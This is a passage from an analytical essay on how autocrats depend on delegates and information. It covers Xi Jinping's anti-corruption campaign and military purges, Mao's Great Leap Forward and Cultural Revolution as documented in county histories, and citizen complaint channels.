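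This may be why personalist regimes often end violently. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite research that found such regimes were more likely to give way to state failure when they collapsed. According to Atherton, a journalist reporting on another study, they are also especially prone to rebellions in which part of the army breaks away and fights. Gaddafi was killed in 2011 in the civil war that ended his rule. Succession can go much more smoothly when a ruler dies of natural causes, as when Kim Il Sung's son succeeded him in North Korea in 1994. But such a ruler has usually kept his circle under control until the end, so these cases don't show what would have happened if he had been overthrown.

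### Rebels who share the army

Some rulers have depended on powerful commanders for years without being overthrown. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine found that African regimes founded by rebels seldom broke down between 1960 and 2017 and had fewer coups than the continent's other authoritarian regimes.

Their explanation starts during the rebellion. A rebel leader has to give his commanders real control or he would lose battles. By the time they win, they have worked together through a long and dangerous war, so each side has good reason to believe the other's promises. Other rulers lack this history, so giving a strong general control of the army is a much bigger gamble for them.

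As evidence of power-sharing, Meng and Paine show that rebel regimes more often appointed a defence minister, usually a senior figure from the rebellion. The measure is reasonable, since a ruler who fears his generals may leave the post empty or keep it for himself, but it is rough because a minister can hold the title without controlling any troops.

Victorious rebels also replace the old state's army with their own, which removes the officers most likely to overthrow them. The low number of coups might therefore be due to this replacement as much as to trust. Rebel movements that quarrelled badly were presumably less likely to win, so the ones that reached power may have been unusually united from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare victorious rebels who shared control of the new army with those who didn't.

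Even so, these regimes are hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong delegate will eventually betray his ruler. The guardianship dilemma is evidently less severe where the ruler and his commanders have reason to trust each other. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda also observe that leaders of rebel regimes rarely try to take more power.

### A smaller circle

The eight questions cover who chooses a ruler's delegates and whom those delegates obey, but not how much of the work of governing he does himself. A ruler could score close to 1 and still leave nearly every decision to other people, as Gaddafi did with daily administration. Personalist rule doesn't give a ruler more time, and it may leave him with fewer capable delegates.

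Personalist rule makes a ruler less dependent on any particular person. The officers on Gaddafi's original council could have removed him by acting together, whereas a cousin who owed his post in the security services to Gaddafi was much easier to replace. This added safety probably helps explain why rulers adopt personalist rule.

A personalist ruler still needs others to fight for him. In August 1980, five years after he began to dismantle the council, Gaddafi needed East German military advisers to help crush a revolt by an air force unit at Tobruk. After another failed coup in 1993 implicated members of a formerly allied tribe, he relied entirely on one guard force to protect the regime. He now depended on a narrower group of relatives, guards and foreigners instead of colleagues who could bargain with him, but the evidence gives little reason to think he depended on delegates any less.

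## Xi Jinping's discipline of party and military officials

Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese Communist Party in November 2012 and soon began a campaign against corruption that continues today. By January 2026 the authorities had punished more than 7.2 million people, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in United Daily News's *Over a million graft cases in China in 2025*. Since 2023 the campaign has also removed most of the country's top generals, including several whom Xi had promoted.

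### How a case proceeds

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) is the party's internal investigator. Its secretary, Li Xi, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top ruling group, so the investigators answer to the party leadership. No court supervises them. Provinces, cities and counties have their own commissions. The CCDI also sends temporary inspection teams into provinces, ministries and state companies to read files, interview staff and collect complaints. Other investigators follow up the leads these teams find.

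In 2018 China created a National Supervisory Commission, with local branches, which shares offices and staff with the party's investigators. The commission gave these investigators legal authority over public employees who aren't party members, such as managers of state hospitals. According to the political scientist Christopher Carothers, the party then revised its rules to fit the new commission and to make officials more accountable for their subordinates' offences. This gives officials more reason to watch their subordinates, but also to hide what they did.

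A serious case goes through these steps:

1. A complaint or an inspection produces a lead, and investigators decide whether to open a case.
2. They may detain the suspect, under the 2018 law for up to three months and then for three more, without access to a lawyer. They detained 47,000 people in 2025, as Yang (2026) reports in *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work*.
3. The party decides on a punishment, from a warning up to expulsion. If the suspect belongs to the Central Committee, the party's body of several hundred senior officials, the Politburo decides and the committee's next full meeting, or plenum, confirms it.
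4. If investigators suspect a crime, they pass the case to prosecutors, who can take it to court.

The armed forces have their own discipline commission, prosecutors and courts.

Few cases reach court. Investigators took action against people about 1.4 million times in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's summary of discipline work. Half of these cases ended in a warning talk or criticism, and 41% in a light punishment or a change of post. Only 4% involved serious violations with suspected crimes.

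### More than half a million people a year

In 2018 the authorities punished a record 621,000 people, according to Carothers. The total was about the same in 2023 and then rose by nearly half in one year.

| Period | Cases opened | People punished | Punished at provincial or ministerial level and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 626,000 | 610,000 | 49 |
| 2024 | 877,000 | 889,000 | 73 |
| 2025 | 1,012,000 | 983,000 | 69 |
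| January–September 2026 | 800,000 | 680,000 | 105 |

These figures come from the commission itself, as reported in China Daily's *China's disciplinary authorities punish 610,000 individuals in 2023* (2024), by Sun (2025) for the 2024 totals, and by United Daily News and Xinhua. Punishments bunch at the end of the year, so the lower figure in the last row need not mean a decline. In 2024, only 589,000 of the 889,000 punishments came in the first nine months, according to Bloomberg's *China punished 589,000 people for graft in nine months* (2024). If 2026 follows the same pattern, the year's total will pass a million.

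The jump in senior punishments in 2026 may partly reflect cases opened in 2025, many of which presumably ended in 2026. The authorities opened cases against 115 senior officials in 2025, 42 more than in 2024 (Cao, 2026, *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025*). New senior cases then fell, from 90 in the first nine months of 2025 to 73 in the same months of 2026, according to figures compiled by the Singapore newspaper Zaobao (2026).

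The totals measure investigators' activity, so they can't show how much corruption there was. A rise could mean more bribery, more inspectors or a lower threshold for opening a case.

Xi cannot have chosen more than a tiny fraction of the people punished himself. In the first nine months of 2026 the commissions received 847,000 accusations against officials. One person reading them for fourteen hours a day, at ten minutes each, would need nearly 28 years. But a ruler can easily consider 73 senior cases in nine months. Xi's motives may therefore explain which senior officials are punished but very little about punishments in the villages, where local inspectors choose whom to punish. About 69% of the people punished in 2026 were villagers, company employees and others who were not officials.

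### A clean-up, a purge or a warning to everyone

Xi may really want to reduce corruption, or he may be using the campaign to break up rivals' networks. He may also want every official to feel at risk, because officials who can't tell what might set off an investigation will be careful to obey.

Proof that the accused took bribes doesn't settle whether they were targeted for corruption or for their ties to a rival. Suppose 100 officials owe their careers to the ruler and 100 to his rival, and half of each group are corrupt. If investigators arrest five of the ruler's officials and 20 of the rival's, all 25 may be guilty, but a corrupt official in the rival's group was four times as likely to be caught. Researchers therefore have to compare the officials whom investigators targeted with those they left alone.

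*Weapons of the Powerful* (2017), by Jiangnan Zhu and Dong Zhang, studies changes of provincial leadership, using the relative informal power of new leaders and their predecessors as a sign of competition between them. Such competition raised the number of investigations of senior officials by up to 20%. This is good evidence that factional rivalry affects investigations, but most of them need another explanation.

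In *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (2018), Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu found that officials with personal ties to Xi Jinping seemed to be exempt from investigation, while ties to the other six members of the Standing Committee offered no special protection. They also found considerable support for the view that the campaign was a real attack on corruption. These findings are compatible, since a ruler may dislike corruption and still spare his friends. However, the study covers only the campaign's early years, and the military cases since 2023 show that ties to Xi no longer protect people reliably.

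The uncertainty reading is harder to test because it predicts punishment across all factions, as an honest clean-up would. The risk to an ordinary member is fairly low. The party has just over 100 million members and disciplined 680,000 people in 2024, so the chance of being disciplined that year was just under 0.7%. If that chance stayed the same every year and was equal for all members, about 18% would be punished during a 30-year career. The risk is much higher for the elite. The October 2026 plenum alone confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from a Central Committee that had 376 members and alternates in 2022, or about 9%.

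Yang reports that 26,000 people turned themselves in during 2025, so some officials are clearly frightened. But guilty people would also turn themselves in during an honest campaign, so the surrenders don't show whether this one is honest.

The party also delegates power to its investigators, and it has to investigate them as well. In 2025 it opened cases against 4,119 of its own discipline staff and punished 3,763 (Yang, 2026, *China's disciplinary bodies penalize over 3,700 staff in 2025*). Only 120 of the CCDI's 133 members attended its plenum in January 2026, the lowest attendance rate at such a meeting since 1986 by the Wall Street Journal's count. Many of the absentees were senior officers, though absence doesn't prove that someone is under investigation.

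### Officials who respond by doing less

An anti-corruption campaign can make officials more honest but also lead them to get less done. In *Frightened Mandarins* (2022), Erik Wang compared Chinese localities that investigations reached at different times. He found that local officials proposed fewer land-development projects after investigations began. He argues that ordinary work attracts attention, so officials with something to hide do less of it.

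A small increase in the risk of investigation can be enough to stop an official from proposing a project. Suppose a new industrial estate would improve his career prospects by 2 units, but any new project brings a 1% chance that somebody will look through his old files and find an offence that would set him back 100 units. The expected loss is 1, so he proposes the estate. If a campaign raises the chance to 3%, the expected loss is 3, so he doesn't propose it, and the town loses the project whether or not it was corrupt.

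The party could respond by punishing idleness too. If doing nothing carries a 30% chance of losing 5, the official expects to lose 1.5 by staying idle and only 1 by proposing something, so he starts making proposals again. He would do better still with a project that makes him look busy but gives inspectors nothing to examine.

The commission does punish this kind of behaviour. In 2025 it dealt with 119,418 cases of officials shirking responsibility, doing nothing, acting recklessly or only pretending to act, according to a United Daily News report on breaches of the party's conduct code (2026). These made up about 85% of its cases of "formalism and bureaucratism". The category includes both timid and reckless officials, so it isn't a count of those who had stopped working out of fear. A rise in the number might also result from stricter enforcement.

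Xi criticised officials in a January 2026 speech because some directives were not applied or were applied incorrectly, ABC Color reported in *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). The party journal Qiushi published the speech that October, according to the same report. Xi had been disciplining officials for 13 years by the time he gave the speech. Officials' fear may be one reason directives were not applied properly, but so may the number of levels of government that orders pass through between Beijing and a village.

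### The generals since 2023

China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs. It is both a party body and a state body, normally with the same members in each. In October 2022 it had seven members, Xi and six officers.

The current wave of removals began with the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles. In 2023 a team under Zhang Shengmin, the head of military discipline, investigated the force and removed commanders accused of corruption, according to Soha (2026), a Vietnamese outlet summarising the New York Times. In July 2023 Xi brought in a naval officer, Wang Houbin, to command the force, but the party expelled him in October 2025.

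The investigators then moved on to other services and higher ranks. The table lists the most senior officers to fall.

| Officer | Main post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Fenghe | Defence minister until March 2023 | The party expelled him in June 2024. A court reportedly gave him a suspended death sentence in May 2026. |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister, March–October 2023, and CMC member | The same steps as Wei |
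| Miao Hua | CMC member in charge of political work and senior appointments | The authorities suspended him in November 2024, and the party expelled him in October 2025. |
| He Weidong | CMC vice-chairman | The party expelled him in October 2025. |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior CMC vice-chairman | Investigation from January 2026, expulsion from the party and army in September |
| Liu Zhenli | CMC member and chief of the Joint Staff Department | The same steps as Zhang |

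The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reported the two death sentences, each with a two-year reprieve. China usually commutes such sentences to life in prison. The steps against Zhang Youxia are better documented. The authorities put him and Liu under investigation on 24 January, according to The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* (2026). China's legislature removed him from the state commission in late August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). The Politburo approved the case against him on 21 September, and the plenum confirmed his expulsion on 29 October.

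Xinhua's notice, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), accuses both men of forming cliques, being disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taking large bribes to help others win promotion. Their cases were to go to military prosecutors, and the notice describes their crimes as suspected. It doesn't name anyone in the cliques or describe any disloyal act, so the idea that Zhang plotted against Xi is an inference.

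The plenum disciplined 34 members and alternates of the Central Committee. China Military Online's text of the communiqué (2026) lists 16 officers and 18 civilians. The party expelled all of them except the financial regulator Li Yunze, who lost only his party posts. According to a Japanese analysis republished by HeadTopics, *Top five Chinese military leaders purged* (2026), eight of the civilians came from state-owned arms makers, so about 70% of the group had military connections. The officers included Zhong Shaojun, who had served Xi as a secretary since the 2000s and later ran the CMC's general office.

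### Who is left on the commission

By November 2026 the CMC had two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin. The plenum promoted Zhang to the Politburo but filled none of the CMC's vacancies. The defence minister, Dong Jun, has held his post for nearly three years without a CMC seat. According to the HeadTopics analysis, the posts of chief of joint staff and head of political work are also vacant, and deputies are standing in.

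The shortage extends further down. About 30 generals have come under investigation since 2023 and another nine have disappeared from public view, according to UA.News's *Likely new PLA theatre chiefs spotted at China's plenum* (2026), which summarises the South China Morning Post. Reporters inferred who was probably running the five regional commands from the badges nine officers wore to the plenum. China had not announced these appointments, so the officers may hold the posts only temporarily.

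The five missing commission members also create a problem of attention, because the decisions they used to make must now go to Xi, to Zhang Shengmin or to an acting deputy. An acting deputy whose boss has just been arrested has good reason to refer awkward questions upward, as Kaganovich did with Stalin. No available record shows whether this is happening. Three Taiwanese officials told the New York Times that the campaign would keep the army busy with its own problems, but the forces have kept operating. On 12 November another Taiwanese security official, Joseph Wu, wrote that dozens of Chinese warships had held unannounced exercises in recent weeks.

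### What analysts expect next

Xi's priority in the armed forces is political loyalty, although he also cares about readiness for war, according to Neil Thomas of the Asia Society (UA.News, *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, 2026, citing the Japan Times). If Thomas is right, political officers and inspectors should keep rising faster than field commanders. Zhang Shengmin fits this view, because he spent most of his career in political work and once commanded a platoon. Thomas also notes that, before Zhang, nobody had joined the Politburo between party congresses since 1994 (Mint, *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*, 2026).

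In *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), the political scientist Victor Shih argues that Mao Zedong spent his last years surrounding himself with inexperienced or compromised officials because they couldn't threaten him. If Xi is doing the same in the army, his new commanders should have blemished records or few allies. Thomas's account fits better if Xi picks people he has long trusted. Outsiders will find it difficult to tell which explanation is right, since a commander with no network of his own may also be loyal, but the careers of the next five commission members should help.

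The HeadTopics analysis is the most sceptical about Xi's strength. It contrasts him with Mao and Deng Xiaoping, who quickly replaced the powerful officers they purged, and concludes that Xi is struggling to contain disorder he caused. It also notes that the plenum's resolution stresses collective leadership and opposes arbitrary decisions by individuals, language that had gone out of use as Xi concentrated power. Xi may have accepted this as a concession to colleagues in return for another term. But the communiqué also praises "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building" and calls for stronger central leadership, so if this was a concession, he may have given up little.

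The party gives a more positive account, in which the campaign has removed serious hidden dangers from the party, the state and the military, according to Xinhua's English text of the communiqué (2026). If so, investigations of senior officers should become rarer and the empty seats should soon fill up. The party congress in the second half of 2027 must choose a new leadership, so continued vacancies will be much harder to explain as caution.

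### Strength, distrust or poor information

Xi has been strong enough to remove these generals. Nobody has reported any armed resistance, and a weak ruler would be unlikely to dare to arrest the army's most senior officer. This agrees with Sudduth's finding that rulers purge soldiers when the risk of a coup is low. But the vacancies suggest that Xi has trouble finding good generals to replace them.

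Xi also knew the most important of them, Zhang Youxia, well. The two had known each other since childhood, and their fathers fought together in the 1940s, according to LB.ua. Xi kept Zhang on in 2022, when Zhang was 72. If Xi misjudged Zhang, more time and closer acquaintance would probably not have helped him judge anyone else much better.

Five of the six officers whom Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission or kept on it in 2022 had been purged by early 2026, too many to blame on ordinary bad luck. If half of China's generals had bought promotions and Xi had an 80% chance of judging each one correctly, he would approve 40 honest generals and ten corrupt ones from 100 candidates. A fifth of his choices would be bad, and the chance of at least five bad choices out of six would be about one in 600.

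Five bad choices out of six is roughly what one would expect from the same vetting if 95 out of 100 generals had something to hide. Xi would then approve four of the five honest generals and 19 of the 95 corrupt ones. The charges could therefore all be true without explaining why he removed these men in particular, since he could have found something against almost anyone. He might have started to distrust them for some other reason and sent in the inspectors afterwards.

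Another explanation is that the cases may be connected. One arrested general can give evidence against the next, so a single early mistake could bring down several people. Xi may also have known about the bribes in 2022 and tolerated them until something else changed. Bloomberg reported in January 2024, citing people familiar with American intelligence, that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If Xi learned of problems like that only in 2023, he had been badly informed about his forces as well as the men who led them.

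Xi now depends heavily on Zhang Shengmin. Zhang has few military allies left who could challenge his account, and he may help to select and vet the new commanders. He became head of military discipline in 2017, six years before the Rocket Force investigation. If the officers who have since fallen were selling promotions during those years, Zhang either failed to notice, kept quiet or reported it to Xi, who wasn't ready to act. Xi would have difficulty finding out which, because until recently Zhang was responsible for investigating such things in the army.

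## Local records of mass campaigns around the bureaucracy

Xi Jinping disciplines officials through other officials. Mao Zedong, who led China from 1949 until his death in 1976, did that too, but he also appealed directly to villagers, workers and students. In *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, the sociologist Xueguang Zhou cites a count of 25 political campaigns in Mao's 27 years in power. Two of the largest were the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, and the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966. Much of the evidence on both comes from histories that Chinese counties and cities have published since the 1980s.

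### How a campaign works

In Zhou's account, Chinese officials are cautious in ordinary times because few formal rules protect them from a hostile superior. They avoid risks and withhold awkward news. For the same reason, they watch closely for signs of what the ruler wants and follow eagerly once they know. In a campaign, the ruler uses this eagerness by telling all officials which question matters most. This suits a ruler who is short of time, since it replaces settling thousands of questions separately.

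A campaign typically goes through these steps:

1. The ruler reduces his policy to a slogan. In November 1957 Mao declared that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years.
2. He makes examples of a few people. In 1958 he forced the premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun to confess to excessive caution, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast, joined the Politburo.
3. Activists, or work teams sent by higher levels, take the slogan into villages and workplaces.
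4. Localities compete to meet public targets, and newspapers print the records.
5. The ruler ends the campaign, and the regular offices go back to their usual procedures.

Zhou thinks rulers turn to campaigns when a crisis overwhelms the regular offices or exposes their failings, or when they want a sharp change of policy. The Great Leap Forward was a change of policy, as Mao wanted China to industrialise quickly. About 41 million people left farm work between 1957 and 1958.

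### A grain figure on its way to Beijing

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, describe how the competition over harvest claims began. In June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September the record claim for wheat was 64 tonnes. The record claim for rice reached about 450 tonnes, dozens of times what a very good field can produce. People called such claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

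The exaggerated figures then went up through counties and provinces, whose officials had their own reasons to inflate them further. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated the 1958 harvest, by amounts ranging from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong, with Sichuan at 100%. Smaller exaggerations at each level can compound into such numbers. If four levels each add 20%, the reported harvest is about double the real one, and if each adds 42%, it is about four times as large, as in Shandong.

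The leaders in Beijing knew that local officials exaggerated, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes after adjusting for false reporting, and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million.

The state then used the false figure to set how much grain it demanded from the villages. According to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), it aimed to take 80 to 90% of each area's surplus. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes and needs 80 for food and seed. If it reports the truth, the state takes 85% of the 20-tonne surplus and leaves 83 tonnes. If it reports 140, the state takes 85% of a mostly fictitious 60-tonne surplus and leaves 49. Between 1957 and 1959 the amount the state took rose by 40% while output fell by 13%. When officials couldn't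 find the grain they had reported, they accused farmers of hiding it and searched their homes.

Mao, meanwhile, worried about having too much grain. He proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell by about 10% in 1959. China exported a record 4.2 million tonnes of grain that year. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959–61 range from about 16 million to more than 30 million.

Mao had bypassed the planners in Beijing, but he still relied on provincial and county officials for his figures, and the campaign had shut down most ways of checking them. Without private grain markets, rising prices couldn't reveal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated the "sputnik" harvests, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders and to keep the real numbers in case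 Beijing asked for them later. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a letter that criticised the false reports but didn't mention famine, and Mao purged him.

### What Beijing knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues infer what Mao knew from where grain went, because nobody can now measure it directly. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to villages. Using provincial data for 1954–66, they find that by 1959 officials were already selling back more grain where the famine was worse, but Beijing didn't move less grain out of the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

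Provincial officials therefore seem to have known of the famine about two years before Beijing acted. But the grain data can't show whether the central government didn't know or knew and didn't care. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao would not have accepted millions of deaths among the peasants, who were his base of support, and that he later lost much of his authority because of the famine. This shows that the famine hurt Mao, but he may still have gambled that it would end soon.

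Beijing's behaviour before and after the famine is better evidence of ignorance. After floods in 1954, the government cut its grain collection in Hubei province from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes, which shows it could adjust when it knew about a disaster. Mao learned only in October 1960 about Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died, most of them by that April. He then sent colleagues to investigate and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961.

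But his ignorance was partly his own doing. A few reports of shortages did reach Beijing in 1959. The leadership told the local officials concerned to find a solution, and several months later they replied that everything was under control.

### Ambition and fear

Some provinces took far more grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) links the difference to the career prospects of provincial leaders, who sat on the party's Central Committee as either full members or lower-ranking alternates. An alternate could hope for full membership, which brought much more status and power. A full member had less to gain, because the next step was the Politburo. It had only about 20 seats, and a man without a record from the early revolution could rarely get one (Farley, 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*).

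Kung and Chen found that provinces led by alternate members collected about 3% more excess grain than provinces led by full members, and had about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. In a province of 30 million, that is about 33,000 additional deaths. Political rank alone accounted for 16.83% of the excess death rate.

Alternates may also have differed from full members in ways other than ambition, such as age or the kind of province they ran. Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) therefore compares leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups, who should have been much alike. The gap in grain collection between these leaders was three times the gap between all alternates and all full members. This strengthens the case for ambition, although China had fewer than 30 provinces, so only a handful of leaders can have been close to the line. Kung suggests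 that Mao promoted some radical full members just before the Leap to show the others that zeal could still be rewarded. *A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2014), a reply to the 2011 study, considers political loyalty alongside career incentives.

He and Wu emphasise fear instead. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, then turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as enemies. Many were local officials, and criticising grain collection was one of the main reasons for being branded. He and Wu found the number of victims in 1,389 counties, an average of 180 per county, and compared it with what happened during the Leap.

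He and Wu count a county as over-collecting if the state left less than 165 kilograms of grain per person for the year, roughly the subsistence level. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to over-collect than one with 55, and its death rate was about 8% higher. Officials in counties with more victims also exaggerated their harvests more. He and Wu control for the richness of the land, because counties with richer land had more victims relative to their population and might have lost more grain anyway. They also found no sign that heavily purged counties were already following a different trend before 1957.

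Officials stood to lose by telling the truth whether ambition or fear drove them, and the two motives could easily have operated together. A county official had little chance of joining the Central Committee but good reason to fear a labour camp, so fear may explain more at the bottom of the hierarchy and ambition more at the top.

### The attack on the party itself

The famine weakened Mao within the party, and in 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution to remove Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, and other officials he distrusted. Students formed Red Guard groups, workers also organised, and both attacked the officials above them. Many of the rebels came from within the party. Stanford News (2019), reporting on the sociologist Andrew Walder's work, describes party officials seizing power from their superiors.

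*Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (Walder 2014) uses the published histories of 2,213 cities and counties, nearly every one in China outside Tibet. Rebels overthrew the local government in just under half of these places in January 1967, and in more than three-quarters by the end of March. Rival rebel groups then fought each other, most heavily that summer. From early 1968, new local governments, run largely by soldiers, put down the rebels and began hunting for hidden enemies.

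Walder recorded 14,313 violent or repressive events and who was responsible for them.

| | Rebels | Authorities | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of events | 56% | 40% | 3% |
| Deaths | 37,046 (21%) | 130,378 (74%) | 8,802 (5%) |
| Injuries | 118,691 (46%) | 132,722 (51%) | 8,421 (3%) |
| People persecuted in other ways | 533,264 (5%) | 9,496,112 (91%) | 350,230 (3%) |

The rebels caused more incidents, but the authorities killed more than three times as many people. Most of the rebels' victims died in fighting between rival groups, and rebel attacks on government offices killed only 185 people. One campaign by the new authorities, "Cleansing the Class Ranks", accounted for 96,109 deaths from executions, brutal interrogations and suicides. It came mostly after local governments were working again, so the killing went far beyond what the authorities needed to restore order.

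### What the county histories leave out

The recorded totals are much lower than the real ones, because local histories often describe widespread violence without giving a number, and Walder counted those cases as zero. Provincial editors also set different reporting policies. The histories from Tianjin report 343 deaths and those from Beijing 5,807, although the cities were about the same size. In Jiangsu province the local histories report 3,877 deaths, while another official publication gives more than 30,000.

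Walder estimated the missing deaths by comparing the histories with internal party records. In 17 places outside Guangxi, a region with unusually detailed investigations, the published histories reported on average 27% of the deaths in those records. Correcting for this, and treating histories that report no deaths as missing data, gives a national total of about 1.16 million. Applying the death rate in the same internal records to the whole population gives 1.53 million. He therefore put the total between 1.1 and 1.6 million. His later work, which covers nearly 34,000 episodes, puts it at 1.6 million. An earlier study of 1,520 county histories, *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside*, estimated between 750,000 and 1.5 million rural deaths. All of these estimates depend heavily on the correction, and 17 places are a small sample to base it on.

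The finding that the authorities did most of the killing is probably more reliable than the totals. The official account of the period stresses the chaos the rebels caused, so local editors had more reason to play down killings by the authorities than killings by rebels. If they did, the authorities' true share was above 74%.

Censorship affects the study of the Great Leap too. He and Wu found no count of purge victims for about a third of the 2,062 counties they searched, though death rates in these counties weren't noticeably different from those in the other counties. A chronicle of events can also give the number of dead without recording who ordered the killing or what the county told Beijing.

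### Why Mao needed the army

Mao had urged people to rebel, but many groups claimed to act for him, and he could hardly judge between them in some 2,000 cities and counties. The party committees that normally settled such disputes had collapsed. The army was the only national organisation that could still carry out orders everywhere, and by the end of March 1967 soldiers had intervened in 70% of the places in Walder's data.

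This didn't stop the fighting. According to Walder and Chu (2020), the army's task was to help the rebels establish a new political order, so local commanders had to work out which rebels to help. Dong and Walder show in *A Decade of Upheaval* that different branches of the armed forces in Feng County backed different sides, which deepened the split. By the end of 1967, only 18% of localities had a new government, called a revolutionary committee. By November 1968, 91.5% did, and army officers sat on these committees alongside rebel leaders and selected party officials.

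Mao had escaped his dependence on party officials by relying more on soldiers, who were harder to remove. In 1969 the party named the defence minister, Lin Biao, Mao's successor. Lin died in a plane crash two years later while fleeing the country, and the party accused him of plotting to kill Mao.

### Campaigns today

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, who became China's next dominant leader, told his colleagues to "rely on the masses, but do not launch campaigns" (quoted in Elizabeth Perry's *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*). Campaigns continued, but they now mobilise officials more than crowds. Zhou counts Xi's anti-corruption drive among these campaigns.

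Zhou saw a smaller campaign before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, in a province where he was doing fieldwork. To prevent unrest, the provincial government sent officials from its own offices to every township in the areas around Beijing, and county governments sent theirs to every village. This went on for several months. Party committees can do this because their authority extends across departments, so they can take staff from the education or transport office and give them all one job while their normal work waits.

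Such a campaign can get a lot done quickly, but some of the old problems remain. *The Campaign-Style Governance* (Xiang 2024) describes how each level of government raises the target before passing it down and how the original goal gets distorted. Officials may also use a campaign to settle scores. Zhou quotes a complaint by the Qianlong emperor, who hunted sorcerers in 1768, that if he was strict in one or two cases, all his officials rushed to be strict.

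Long campaigns also wear people out. China's attempt to eliminate Covid relied on neighbourhood committees, party members and volunteers. The Diplomat (2022) judged this mobilisation useful in a crisis but unsuited to governing indefinitely, as people and businesses put up with repeated testing. The government abandoned the policy in December 2022.

Researchers disagree about whether repeating campaigns helps. Zhou argues that frequent campaigns become routine and stop jolting officials into action. In *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, Shen, Wang and Zhang accept that one-off campaigns bring quick results that don't last, but argue that regular ones can have lasting effects on firms that have captured their local regulators. A regular campaign against such firms seems more likely to work if inspectors can measure the results themselves. If they have to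 rely on local officials' reports, the officials can learn to produce the figures inspectors want each time.

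## Experiments and internal records on petitions, complaints and controlled media

A ruler who doubts his officials' figures can invite citizens to write to him. If someone writes that a county clinic has had no doctor since March, the ruler learns that the writer is unhappy but still expects the government to help, and that somebody in the county isn't doing his job. The county chief may be glad for his superiors to know what villagers want, but the same letter also shows them what he has failed to provide, so he has reason to stop it.

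People in China can complain to the government at a petition office, by hotline, on a government website or through an app. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) reports that other autocracies, including Egypt, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, have also set up online complaint platforms. Most of the detailed evidence comes from China.

### What people tell a ruler voluntarily

Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) examines how communist regimes in Europe and China learned about discontent. It distinguishes channels that register discontent after people express it openly, such as a police report on a strike, from channels that let rulers anticipate it. For example, a letter complaining that a clinic has no doctor can give officials time to send one before the writer joins a protest. According to New Books Network, Dimitrov argues that such methods let some autocracies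 reduce the dictator's dilemma.

Dimitrov, whose research includes the archives of communist Bulgaria, argues that rulers could learn more from complaints than from secret-police reports because people complained voluntarily. An informer overhears people who are guarding their words, and he may exaggerate to impress his handler. Someone who complains about her own clinic wants to be believed, so she has reason to give details that officials can check. She also shows some trust in the authorities, because otherwise she wouldn't bother to write. A fall in complaints could mean that people had lost this trust.

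A ruler who receives fewer petitions would have trouble telling whether government has improved or people have lost trust in it. If 1,000 people have a grievance and 40% of them write to him, he receives 400 letters. If he receives 200 the next year, officials may have solved half the problems, or half the writers may have given up. He needs a second source, such as a survey, to know which.

Citizens' complaints also give a ruler little information about plots among senior officials. Todor Zhivkov had led Bulgaria since 1954 when his own colleagues removed him from power in November 1989, and letters about housing and clinics could hardly have warned him.

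### Writing to the mayor

People will keep complaining only if somebody answers. In the model in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (Distelhorst and Hou 2017), a citizen weighs the effort of writing against the value of a solution and the chance of getting one. If a solution is worth five hours of her time and writing takes one hour, she writes as long as she thinks the chance is above 20%. Every ignored letter lowers her estimate of that chance, and eventually she stops writing. A government that wants to hear about serious problems therefore has to answer dull letters too.

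Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 letters from invented citizens to the "Mayor's Mailboxes" of Chinese prefectures in 2012 and 2013 to find out how often officials answer. A prefecture is the level between a province and a county, and has nearly four million people on average. The letters were about income support, the minimum wage, business taxes or how to start a company. Officials gave a helpful answer to 532 letters, or 43%. They helped 46% of the supposed migrant workers and 45% of the supposed recent graduates, so there was no sign that mayors' offices favoured better-off writers.

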